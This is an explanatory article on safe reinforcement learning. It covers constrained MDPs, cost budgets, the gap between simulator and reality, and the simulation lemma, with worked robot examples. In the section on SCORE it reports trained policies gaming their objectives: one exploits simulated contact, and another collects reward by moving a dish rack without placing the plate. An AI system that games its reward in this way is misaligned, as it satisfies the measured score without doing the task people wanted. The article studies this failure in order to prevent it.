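# Safe reinforcement learning with conservative dynamics models, and the gap between simulator and real environment

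## Policies, safety constraints and models of the environment

Safe reinforcement learning studies programs that learn to act by trial and error and must keep the harm they cause below a set limit. Much of the trial and error happens inside a model of the environment, where mistakes hurt nobody. But every model is wrong somewhere, so a program that stays within its limit in the model may exceed it in the real environment. One way to reduce this risk is to use a conservative dynamics model, which overstates the danger or understates the reward wherever it may be wrong. Behaviour that looks safe in the model is then more likely to be safe in the real environment.

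### Rewards, costs and a budget

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the system is in a state s, such as the joint angles and velocities of a walking robot. The learner chooses an action a, such as a set of motor torques, and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities are the system's dynamics. If they depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training is a search for a good policy.

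A good policy has a high return. The agent receives a reward r(s, a) at each step, and the return J(π) is the expected sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

Harm could enter this sum as negative reward, but then enough reward would buy any amount of harm. The usual framework for safe reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), keeps a separate account. Each step also incurs a cost c(s, a), and the task is to

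maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where the cost return C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is the budget. In robotics, as As, Qu and colleagues (2025) note in *SPiDR*, the reward can draw the robot towards a goal while the cost counts its collisions. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, C(π) is roughly the probability of failure, a reading that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. They trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, who proved that with finitely many states and actions an optimal policy needs no memory of the past. It may, however, have to choose between actions at random.

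### Simulators and learned models

The policy must eventually work in the real environment, whose dynamics p* nobody knows exactly. A half-trained policy makes many mistakes. In the real environment, each mistake takes real time, and some can damage expensive hardware or injure people. Developers therefore do much of the training in a model with dynamics p̂, which they can run as often as they like.

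One kind of model is the simulator, a program that engineers write by hand from the laws of physics, usually with adjustable parameters such as mass and friction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that current simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. According to As and colleagues, simulators can produce the equivalent of hours of real experience in minutes of computing. The speed comes partly from simplification. Most simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend under load, and reduce contact between surfaces to points or springs. They rarely model batteries, so a simulated motor keeps its full torque when a real one would weaken.

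The other kind is the learned dynamics model, which is fitted statistically to recorded data and predicts what follows from a given state and action. A policy can train inside it just as in a simulator. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent called Dreamer 4 that was trained this way. Hafner and colleagues fitted a model to recorded play of the video game Minecraft, trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions, and then improved the policy by reinforcement learning on sequences that the model generated. The policy then obtained diamonds in the actual game, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised in it. Minecraft stood in for settings such as robotics, where practice with a partly trained policy is often unsafe. The model still makes small errors that can build up from frame to frame,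 so Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to its past frames to make it less sensitive to them.

A simulator tends to be wrong where its designers simplified the physics or set a parameter badly, which may include situations the real robot encounters every day. A learned model is wrong mostly where it has little data. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic way to use a learned model, which is to find a policy in the model, run it in the real environment, refit the model to the new data, and repeat. More data improve the model, but the robot has to collect them with policies found in the earlier, less accurate version.

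The term "sim-to-real gap" usually refers both to the difference between p̂ and p* and to the resulting loss of reward or safety. Aljalbout and colleagues call the first the "reality gap" and the second the "performance gap". A large reality gap does not necessarily produce a large performance gap, because a policy loses nothing from model errors in situations it never encounters.

### A robot with two routes

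Suppose a robot must cross a building once per episode. The short route earns a reward of 10, but the robot falls with probability p. The long route earns 6, and the robot never falls. A fall has a cost of 1 and does not reduce the reward. The budget is 0.05 expected falls per episode. Each episode has only one decision, so there is no discounting. The policy is the probability q of taking the short route, so the expected reward is 6 + 4q and the expected cost is pq.

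In reality p = 0.10. The simulator, whose floor has slightly too much grip, puts it at 0.04.

| Policy | Expected reward | Cost in the simulator | Cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short (q = 1) | 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Half and half (q = 0.5) | 8 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Always long (q = 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Training in the simulator gives q = 1, because a cost of 0.04 is within the budget and no other policy has a higher reward. In the real building the same policy has a cost of 0.10, twice the budget. Over a thousand crossings the robot falls about 100 times, whereas the simulator predicts 40 falls and the budget allows 50. The best policy that stays within the budget in the real building is q = 0.5, with a reward of 8. A smaller error in the simulator could also have led to an unsafe policy, because always taking the short route exceeds the budget whenever p is above 0.05.

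The example also shows that the constraint is not equivalent to a fixed penalty. Suppose the designer replaces the budget with a penalty for each fall. In the real environment, the short route is then worth 10 minus a tenth of the penalty, and the two routes tie at a penalty of 40. At 39, the robot always takes the short route and falls twice as often as the budget allows. At 41, it always takes the long route and gives up 2 units of reward to be safer than the budget requires. No fixed penalty makes q = 0.5 the only optimal choice. Many CMDP algorithms do use a penalty, the Lagrange multiplier, but they adjust it during training, raising it while the cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. In the simulator the cost is never over budget, so the multiplier falls to zero, which is correct for the simulator's p but not for the real one.

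### What a budget on the average leaves unprotected

Even with a perfect model, if the robot takes the short route half the time, it still falls once in every twenty episodes, and the constraint allows this. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature. A CMDP gives only a statistical guarantee, so single excursions above the maximum are acceptable as long as their average cost over many episodes stays under the threshold.

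A policy can easily stay within a budget on expected cost while risking rare disasters. An accident with a cost of 100 and a probability of 1 in 2,000 adds 0.05 to the expected cost, as much as a minor fall with a cost of 1 in one episode out of twenty. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to distinguish the two "expectation myopia". The framework also doesn't correct the error if a designer assigns the same cost to a stumble and a fatal collision.

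*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures the cost of the worst episodes, which an average can hide. It uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes. If 90 episodes out of 100 cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each, the mean is 10, within a budget of 25, but the CVaR is 100. On simulated navigation tasks with that budget, five standard algorithms had CVaRs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they are weak evidence that an acceptable average can hide high costs in the worst episodes. Constrained policy optimization provides stronger evidence, because it averaged 19 on one task and would have passed the usual test of mean cost, but its CVaR was 139. On simulated running and walking tasks, several methods kept even the CVaR within budget. Most of the results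 rest on three training runs or fewer.

Stricter rules exist, but they can lower the reward or make learning harder. At q = 0.5, half of the two-route robot's worst tenth of episodes contain a fall, so the CVaR is 0.5, ten times the budget. To bring it down to 0.05, the robot may fall in only one episode out of 200, which means q = 0.05 and a reward of 6.2, hardly better than never using the short route. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers the other options, including a cap on the probability of entering an unsafe state and limits that must hold at every step. The per-step limits are much harder to learn under, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that in practice an external filter often enforces them by overriding the policy's unsafe actions.

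Expected cost has stayed the standard partly because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both. It also gives some protection against single failures, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to such states. A budget of 0.05 expected visits therefore limits the chance of any visit to 5%. Discounting weakens this limit because later visits count for less. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a fall.

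### Where a policy goes, and how wrong the model is there

How much harm a model error does depends on how often the policy runs into it and on how large it is. The measure of the first is occupancy, the share of a policy's discounted time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a robot spends its first two steps on ice and all later ones on concrete, ice has an occupancy of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19 and concrete has the remaining 0.81. If each step on ice costs 1 and each step on concrete costs 0, the cost return is 0.19 / (1 − γ) = 1.9, which equals the sum of the discounted costs, 1 + 0.9. In general, C(π) is the occupancy-weighted average of the cost, divided by 1 − γ.

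For small problems, the CMDP can be written as a linear program whose unknowns are the occupancies, as Ma and colleagues describe. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these occupancies. The dynamics appear only in a balance condition, which requires the occupancy of each state to match the flow into it from the starting states and from earlier steps. If p̂ replaces p* in that condition, the program optimises over occupancies that the real system may be unable to produce.

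A model's error can be measured as the distance between its predicted probability distribution over next states and the true one. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability (half the L1 distance). On the short route, the simulator gives probabilities of 0.04 for a fall and 0.96 for no fall, against 0.10 and 0.90 in reality, so the distance is ½ × (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.06. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, warn that some authors leave out the half. The formula in Ma and colleagues leaves it out and would give 0.12 here. From here on, total variation includes the half.

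Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If the model predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 1.00 metres and it stops at 1.01, the two distributions share no outcome and the distance is 1, the maximum. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which for the robot is 0.01 metres. Total variation can also be the smaller of the two. In an example that Gibbs and Su cite, one distribution sits entirely at 0, while the other puts a probability of 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0. For n = 100, the total variation distance is 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 1, because a probability of 0.01 must move a distance of 100.

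Each distance limits a model's error in expected future cost over a single step, and these errors add up over many steps. With total variation, the single-step error is at most the distance times the range of possible future costs. With Wasserstein distance, it is at most the distance times the steepest rate at which future cost changes between neighbouring states. The Wasserstein version, which As and colleagues build on, works well when nearby states are about equally dangerous, but they are not at the edge of a staircase. If the cost there jumps from 0 to 1 within a centimetre, the steepest rate is at least 100 per metre, and an error of 0.01 metres in the stopping point can account for the whole cost of a fall.

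## Why policies that are safe in simulation fail in reality

The two-route robot fell too often because its simulator had one number wrong, the grip of the floor. Simulators and learned models in use are wrong in many places at once, and training makes the problem worse. It selects policies with high reward and low predicted cost, whether the predicted cost is low because the policy is safe or because the model is wrong. The safety researcher David Woods calls the general difficulty "Doyle's catch", after the control engineer John C. Doyle, who described it with David Alderson in 2010. The catch is that modern simulation tools make it easy to demonstrate almost anything under idealised conditions that rarely hold in reality.

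### Where models go wrong

A simulator can use the right equations with a wrong parameter value. A robot that brakes as hard as it can from 2 metres per second, on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, slides about 34 centimetres. If the simulator assumes 0.6 but the true coefficient is 0.4, the real robot slides about 51 centimetres, and a policy that learned to start braking 40 centimetres from a wall hits the wall. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that some physical properties are hard to measure precisely and change over time, so a value that was right at calibration may be wrong a month later.

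Other errors come from physics that the simulator leaves out. In most simulators, a motor immediately produces exactly the torque that the policy commands. A real motor takes time to respond, does nothing for very small commands and has slack in its gears. At 2 metres per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance. Heat and wear also change the motors and joints during use, so a policy can pass its first real tests and get worse later. Safety measures can widen the gap too, because engineers often add virtual walls to a real robot but not to its simulator, and the policy never learns what to do when a wall stops the robot.

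Missing physics seems to be harder to deal with than wrong parameter values. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a review of 232 works up to November 2026, He and Xu (2026) call structural errors the hardest mismatches, though they don't formally rank them. Their main example is motors. On one four-legged robot, randomizing the simulated dynamics was not enough until engineers also improved the motor model. Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) replaced the motor equations with a neural network, and their policies then worked on the real robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall.

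Contact is also hard to simulate, because contact forces change abruptly and depend on fine surface detail that robot descriptions leave out. Reviewers rank the gap as widest for cloth, rope and other soft objects, though this ranking is a judgement, not a measurement. In experiments by Matas and colleagues (2018), simulator-trained policies succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest real cloth task, but only about 40% of the time at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging. The cloth studies share no benchmark, and of the 43 claims about simulation-to-reality transfer that He and Xu graded, only three came from a controlled comparison that also reported variation between runs.

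A policy can also fail because real sensor data differs from simulated data. Many simulators add sensor noise of a fixed size, whereas real noise varies with distance, surface and motion, and successive errors are correlated. Depth cameras can return no data from shiny or transparent surfaces, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, so a glass door may look like open space. Careful rendering narrows this gap but does not close it. He and Xu cite SplatSim, a system that renders training images from reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained on those images succeeded in 86.25% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

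Sometimes a simulator models the physics adequately but scores the result wrongly. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot pushes a part into a hole, and the simulator counts a success when the part reaches the right depth, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture. Safety costs can be wrong in the same way. Simulators usually check for collisions between simplified shapes at discrete time steps, so they can miss a brief contact and record too low a cost for a motion they otherwise predict correctly.

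People are harder still to simulate. Developers of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, often test them with a second language model playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 165 airline and retail tasks. One agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when 451 real people played the customers, and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators gave higher success rates than the real people did. Simulated customers volunteered all the details at the start and rarely complained. Short turns made up 29% of the human turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. The four models built specifically to imitate people gave lower success rates than the real people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble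 following the role instructions. The real participants were also playing a role, so actual customers may behave differently. The gap of up to 14 points arose without training the agent against these simulators, and such training could widen it.

### Thin data and growing errors in learned models

The data behind a learned model usually contain few dangerous events. Suppose the developers of the two-route robot have no simulator and fit a model to 20 recorded crossings of the short route. If the true probability of a fall is 0.10, there is a 39% chance that the recordings contain at most one fall. The fitted probability is then at most 0.05, and a policy trained in the model always takes the short route. If the operators avoided the short route because it looked slippery, the developers will have fewer than 20 crossings to learn from.

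Errors also build up over a rollout, a sequence of steps in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose a model misplaces a robot by 1 millimetre per step, always in the same direction. If existing errors neither grow nor shrink, the prediction is off by 50 millimetres after 50 steps. If they grow by 10% per step, as they might when a robot starts to topple, the total error reaches about 1.2 metres. If they shrink by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. The same one-step accuracy can therefore be enough for one task but not for another.

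In practice the one-step error also usually grows, because the model has less data to go on as the predicted states drift away from the recorded ones. Predictions from models that generate video may still look convincing, but He and Xu warn that a plausible picture does not establish that the model has the consequences of an action right. They add that if developers train and evaluate a policy in the same model, both stages may share the same error.

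### How the search for a good policy finds the errors

Suppose 20 candidate policies all have a real cost of 0.06, above the budget of 0.05. The model's cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A policy looks safe if its estimate is 0.05 or less, which requires an error at least one standard deviation below zero. Each policy has about a 16% chance of such an error. The chance that all 20 look unsafe is 0.84^20, or about 3%, so there is a 97% chance that at least one looks safe.

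In this example, the model's errors average out to zero across policies, so the bias comes from choosing a policy by its estimate. The lowest of the 20 estimates is 0.041 on average, so the chosen policy appears to have some safety margin. Running more simulated episodes does not help, because the error is in the model's dynamics and affects every episode.

In practice, policies that visit the same states run into the same model errors, so the errors are not independent. If all 20 policies shared a single error, the chance of a false pass would fall back to 16%. But training considers far more than 20 policies. It adjusts the policy thousands of times, each time towards whatever scored better in the model. This can steer the policy into states where the model is badly wrong and which a random sample of policies might never reach.

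A safety budget adds another difficulty. Where more reward means more risk, the best policy uses the whole budget, because it can gain reward by taking the riskier option more often until none is left. Its predicted risk is then exactly 0.05, so any underestimate means that the policy exceeds the budget in reality. The exception is when the policy with the highest reward already looks safe, as it did when the two-route simulator put the fall probability at 0.04.

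If that simulator had estimated the short route's expected cost at 0.08 instead, training would have chosen the route with probability 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625, for a real cost of 0.0625, which is above the budget of 0.05. With an estimate of 0.12, the probability would have been 0.42, the real cost 0.042, and the reward 7.7, slightly below the 8 available within the budget. Training in a simulator whose estimate is equally likely to be 0.02 too low or 0.02 too high therefore produces a policy that exceeds the budget in half of cases.

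The effect appears in an experiment with a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly between cylindrical obstacles, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit on how close the drone could come to them. In 5% of test flights in the training simulator, the drone's centre came within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle or entered one. With a policy trained using a fixed collision penalty, the closest 5% of flights came within 66.5 centimetres. The constrained policy had a 31% lower task cost, partly because it flew through space that the other policy avoided.

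Tan and colleagues then ran the constrained policy, unchanged, in a second simulator with more detailed dynamics and separate flight-control software. Over 100 trajectories, the cost for straying from the desired velocity differed by only 13% between the two simulators, but the deepest incursion into an obstacle, averaged over the trajectories, rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The likely causes were noise missing from the first simulator and a different response from the low-level controller. Comparing velocity tracking alone would have missed the problem, because tracking is averaged over the whole flight and a collision depends on a few centimetres at the closest point.

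Part of the shortfall existed before the simulator changed. Training set a limit of 0.35 on the safety measure, a smoothed version of the worst moment in a flight. On these flights, the measure averaged 0.67 in the training simulator and 0.86 in the second one.

Results on a physical drone were better than the second simulator suggested. The drone repeated a tenth of the test cases without incursion. On a more cluttered course it completed 11 of 12 legs cleanly and intruded by at most 8 centimetres on the other. These are few flights, and the policy was avoiding virtual cylinders represented by physical objects. To address the remaining gap, Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training, which is about the simplest way to make a simulator conservative. A margin of 10 centimetres would be slightly more than the worst incursion they recorded.

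### A shortcut that exists only in the simulator

A single wrong transition in a simulator can make the policy that is best there fail completely in reality. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey et al., 2026) shows this with a five-state example. In the simulator, the shortest path to the goal leads through a state from which the real robot cannot recover. A longer path works both in the simulator and in reality.

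Suppose the shortcut takes two steps and the detour three, with a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and γ = 0.9. In the simulator the shortcut is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.81, so training picks the shortcut. In reality the detour is still worth 0.81, but the shortcut is worth 0. If the simulator is accurate everywhere else, a developer who checks it against recordings of the detour will find no error.

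As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose restricting training in the simulator to actions that a policy trained on real data might have taken. The set of actions to which a policy gives some probability is its support, so the approach is called "support-constrained". Their method, SCORE, starts from a base policy trained to imitate human operators, with 90 to 170 demonstrations per task. The base policy produces an action by transforming random noise. SCORE freezes this policy and trains a second, smaller one in the simulator to pick the noise, so that good actions come up more often. The full version also adds a small correction to each action, which improves precision but loosens the constraint slightly.

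A more familiar remedy is to penalise or limit the distance between the new policy and the base policy, but this can rule out good policies along with bad ones. Suppose the base policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only actions above 2 succeed. The base policy takes such actions about 2% of the time. If the new policy must stay within a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 from the base policy, its average action can be at most 0.5, so it cannot always choose actions above 2. A support constraint lets it always choose them, because the base policy already takes them occasionally.

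Yu and colleagues compared these approaches on eight tasks with a robot arm and a multi-fingered hand, such as gripping a cube, screwing in a light bulb and pouring a ball from one cup to another. The table gives average success rates, with 8 to 24 real trials per task.

| Training method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, imitation only | 1.8% | 37.8% |
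| Unconstrained reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the base policy | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE, noise selection only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE, full version | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unconstrained training in simulation made the robot perform worse in reality than it had before that training. On the six of eight tasks that the unconstrained policy learned in simulation, its success rate fell from 82% in simulation to 24% in reality. The drop is more striking because the simulated tests were generally harder, with more variation in objects and starting positions. This is also why the base policy scored so low in simulation.

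The failures looked like exploitation of the simulator, not just clumsiness. In a task that required pushing a ball into a goal, the unconstrained policy struck the table hard and trapped the ball in a way that worked only with simulated contact. In the light bulb task, it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. The policy penalized for departing from demonstrations exploited a scoring error instead. In a task that required putting a plate in a dish rack, it moved the rack towards the target zone and collected the reward without putting the plate in. It succeeded 67.5% of the time in simulation and never on the real robot.

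SCORE's success depends on what the demonstrations contain. For the cube task, Yu and colleagues trained two base policies, each on 70 good demonstrations plus 40 extra recordings. SCORE reached 40% success when the extra recordings showed more good grasps, and 100% when they showed deliberate misses and drops followed by a second attempt, although the base policy had not improved. In another test, SCORE adapted a policy for gripping bottles to pick up a carrot, raising success from 22% to 67%. It failed with a policy for gripping cups, which had no suitable pinch to build on.

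In theory, SCORE's idealised version is guaranteed to do at least as well in reality as the best policy within the base policy's support. This guarantee rests on two main assumptions, one of which is that new combinations of the base policy's actions never lead to situations that cannot occur in reality. Yu and colleagues expect this to hold if the operators kept a margin of safety and recorded enough data. The definition of support alone does not ensure it, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every range of actions and so excludes none. In practice, the protection comes from the trained network's tendency to produce actions like the recorded ones.

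The other assumption is that the simulator ranks feasible policies in the same order as reality does. A correct ranking is enough for choosing the policy with the highest reward, which is what these experiments tested, without a budget for safety costs. Enforcing a budget also requires the simulator to predict the size of the cost accurately. The two-route simulator correctly ranks the short route as both more rewarding and more dangerous than the long one, but a policy that stays within the budget in that simulator exceeds it in reality.

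## How a small model error becomes a large real cost

The simulation lemma bounds the gap between a model's predicted cost and the real cost by adding up the effects of the model's single-step errors over the whole episode.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version for an algorithm that builds a model while it explores. In a problem with 100 states, rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.9, it guarantees an error in the return below 0.1 only if every transition probability is accurate to about 5 × 10⁻¹², ignoring a constant factor. Later versions measure the model's error by total variation distance and require an accuracy of only about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The version below follows Tangri and Calliess (2026), who state it for costs in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*.

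### From single steps to the cost return

Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards when the policy π acts in the real environment. If the model mispredicts the next state, the error matters only as far as V differs between the states it confuses. The one-step error is therefore

δ(s, a) = Σ [p*(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)] × V(s′), summed over next states s′.

It is positive where reality leads to costlier states than the model predicts.

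To add up these errors, imagine running the policy for j steps in the model and then moving it to the real environment for the rest of the episode. Call the expected cost W_j. W_0 is the real cost return C(π), and as j grows, W_j approaches the cost return in the model, Ĉ(π). W_j and W_{j+1} differ in a single transition, which follows the real dynamics in the first case and the model's in the second. The difference between them is γ^(j+1) times the average of δ over the states and actions that the policy reaches at step j in the model. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) gives the proof in this form. When all the differences are added, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

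C(π) − Ĉ(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × the average of δ(s, a) over the policy's occupancy in the model.

This "telescoping" identity is exact if the model has the right costs and starting states. Jamieson writes it with matrices in 2026 lecture notes on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington. In this form, the inverse of I − γP̂ sums over all future steps, where P̂ holds the model's transition probabilities under the policy.

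In the two-route robot example, the same model error causes a larger gap between real and simulated cost when a fall has lasting consequences. On the short route, the robot falls with probability 0.10 in reality and 0.04 in the simulator. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the real cost is 0.06 higher than the simulated one. If a fallen robot instead stays down and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, with γ = 0.9, a fall costs 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the real cost is 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 higher.

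Finally, suppose the robot must cross again at every step until it falls. Its cost return is 4.74 in reality and 2.65 in the simulator, a difference of 2.09. In the simulator, the robot spends 73.5% of its discounted time on its feet. Each crossing has a one-step error of 0.06 × (10 − 4.74) = 0.316, because the future cost is 10 for a robot that has fallen and 4.74 for one still standing. Multiplying 0.735 by 0.316 and by γ/(1 − γ) = 9, as the identity requires, also gives 2.09.

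### Bounding the one-step error

Developers know neither V nor p*, so they need an upper limit on δ. If no step costs more than c_max, V lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), and δ is at most that range times the total variation distance between the two predictions. This gives the usual form of the simulation lemma:

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γ c_max/(1 − γ)² × ε,

where ε is the average total variation distance over the policy's occupancy in the model. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the model can be wrong at many steps and each wrong step can have consequences for many more.

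Other errors are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) only once. If the starting-state distributions also differ by a total variation distance of ε₀, the bound rises by c_max ε₀/(1 − γ), since an episode starts only once. An error of up to ε_c in each step's cost adds at most ε_c/(1 − γ). *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly splits reward error into "response error", a wrong reward in the right states, and "state-displacement error", the right reward in the wrong states. With γ = 0.99, a cost error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the cost return, but a dynamics error of 0.01 can add 99.

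The Wasserstein version replaces the range of V with its steepest slope. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γL/(1 − γ) × w,

where w is the average Wasserstein distance over the occupancy in the model. Suppose a model always predicts a robot's position 1 centimetre off, and being a metre closer to danger adds at most 5 to the future cost. With γ = 0.99, the real cost return can exceed the predicted one by at most 99 × 5 × 0.01 = 4.95. If the predictions are exact points, the total variation distance is 1 at every step, and that version of the bound gives 9,900 when the largest possible cost is 100.

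L may still contain the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the cost of a single step changes by at most 1 per metre, and the distance between two nearby robots under the same policy is multiplied by k at each step. Then L is at most 1/(1 − γk), as long as γk is below 1. With γ = 0.99, L is at most 9.2 if the policy reduces the distance by 10% per step, and at most 100 if the distance stays the same. If the distance grows by 10% per step, as it might when a robot topples, γk exceeds 1 and this bound no longer applies. As and colleagues assume that L is finite for every policy, in the real environment and in every simulator, which is a strong assumption for robots that can fall over.

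### Long horizons

The following table assumes costs of up to 1 per step, the same starting states, and a total variation error of 0.01 in every state, which means the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong next states. The last column gives a sharper bound from *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible cost | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
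|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.9, the simulation lemma gives a useful bound, since a policy with a predicted cost of 0 has a real cost of at most 0.9. At 0.99, the bound allows almost any cost, and at 0.999 it is ten times the largest possible cost. Guaranteeing that the real cost exceeds the prediction by no more than 1 at γ = 0.99 requires an average model error of about 0.0001, or one misplaced transition in ten thousand.

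Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the way the usual proof handles probability. It lets the model misplace another 1% at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced 200%. They instead track how much probability the two state distributions still share. If each step preserves at least 99% of the overlap, at least 0.99^t remains after t steps, which is 37% after 100 steps and never falls below zero. For costs up to 1, this gives

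|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

where ε is now the largest error in any state. The same reasoning works for a fixed number of steps without discounting. Over 100 steps with an error of 0.01, the older argument allows a difference of 49.5 and the sharper one 36.6.

A simple example reaches this bound, so no tighter bound can be derived from the largest model error alone. In the model, a robot stays in a safe state forever. In reality, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a failure state, where it remains and incurs a cost of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a discounted cost of 0, but the real discounted cost is 49.7.

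The true cost can also reach the simulation lemma's bound of 99 if ε is an average error. Suppose the model is completely wrong about the first step, predicting a safe state when the robot actually goes straight to permanent failure, and right about everything afterwards. The first step has an occupancy of 1 − γ = 0.01, so the average error is 0.01, but the robot's cost is 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99. A model with a low average error can therefore still lead to a large cost if it is badly wrong at one decisive step.

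The real cost is usually much further below the bound. If a fallen robot can get up and each fall adds at most 3 to the future cost, the relevant range of V is 3 instead of 100, and the limit at γ = 0.99 drops from 99 to about 3. Errors also partly cancel when the model is too pessimistic in some states and too optimistic in others, but the bound treats every error as harmful. For the robot that crosses repeatedly, the simulation lemma gives 3.97, nearly twice the true difference of 2.09, because it uses a cost difference of 10 between being down and standing, when the actual difference is 5.26.

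Even when the bound is loose, a small error can do harm because a policy may have no room left in its budget. As and colleagues give an example in which, after one decision, the system stays permanently in either a state with cost 1 and reward 1 or a state with neither. In the simulator, the first action reaches the costly state with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.50. The real probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. If the budget corresponds to a probability of 0.51, training picks the first action because it earns more reward and just meets the budget in the simulator. With γ = 0.99, its real cost is 51.5 against a budget of 50.5. Only the second action is safe, but training passes it over because it earns less reward in the simulator.

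### Correcting the cost inside the model

The average in the telescoping identity runs over the states that the policy visits in the model. This is what makes it possible to guard against model error during training. The cost return in the model comes from an average over the same occupancy, so the two can be combined:

C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of c(s, a) + γδ(s, a) over the occupancy in the model.

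A policy's real cost return exactly equals its cost return in the model when γδ is added to each step's cost. Nobody knows δ, but a developer with an upper limit u(s, a) on it can train with the cost c + γu. Any policy that stays within the budget in the model under this cost also stays within it in reality. A policy can lower its penalty by avoiding states where the model may be wrong, and ordinary training algorithms will find such policies without real trials. CAP (Ma et al.) and SPiDR (As et al.) both build on this idea.

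The identity also works in the other direction, with the average taken over states visited in the real environment and the cost-to-go V computed in the model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) use this form in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. It lets developers compute the model's V and penalise steep slopes in it. But they can only sample the average by running the policy in the real environment, which a safety check before deployment has to avoid.

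A model's average error under one policy is also a poor predictor of its error under another. Suppose the error is 0.001 in the states that an old policy visits, but a new policy, when run in the model, spends 10% of its discounted time in states where the error is 0.5. The new policy's average error is about 0.051, roughly fifty times the old policy's. The developer therefore has to estimate the error in the states that the new policy visits.

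Lobel and Parr show that, when there is no safety budget, the best policy in the model earns at most twice the bound on the model's value error less than the best real policy. Their argument assumes that the best real policy was available during training. With a safety budget, the model may wrongly put that policy's cost over the limit, so a small model error can rule out a much better policy.

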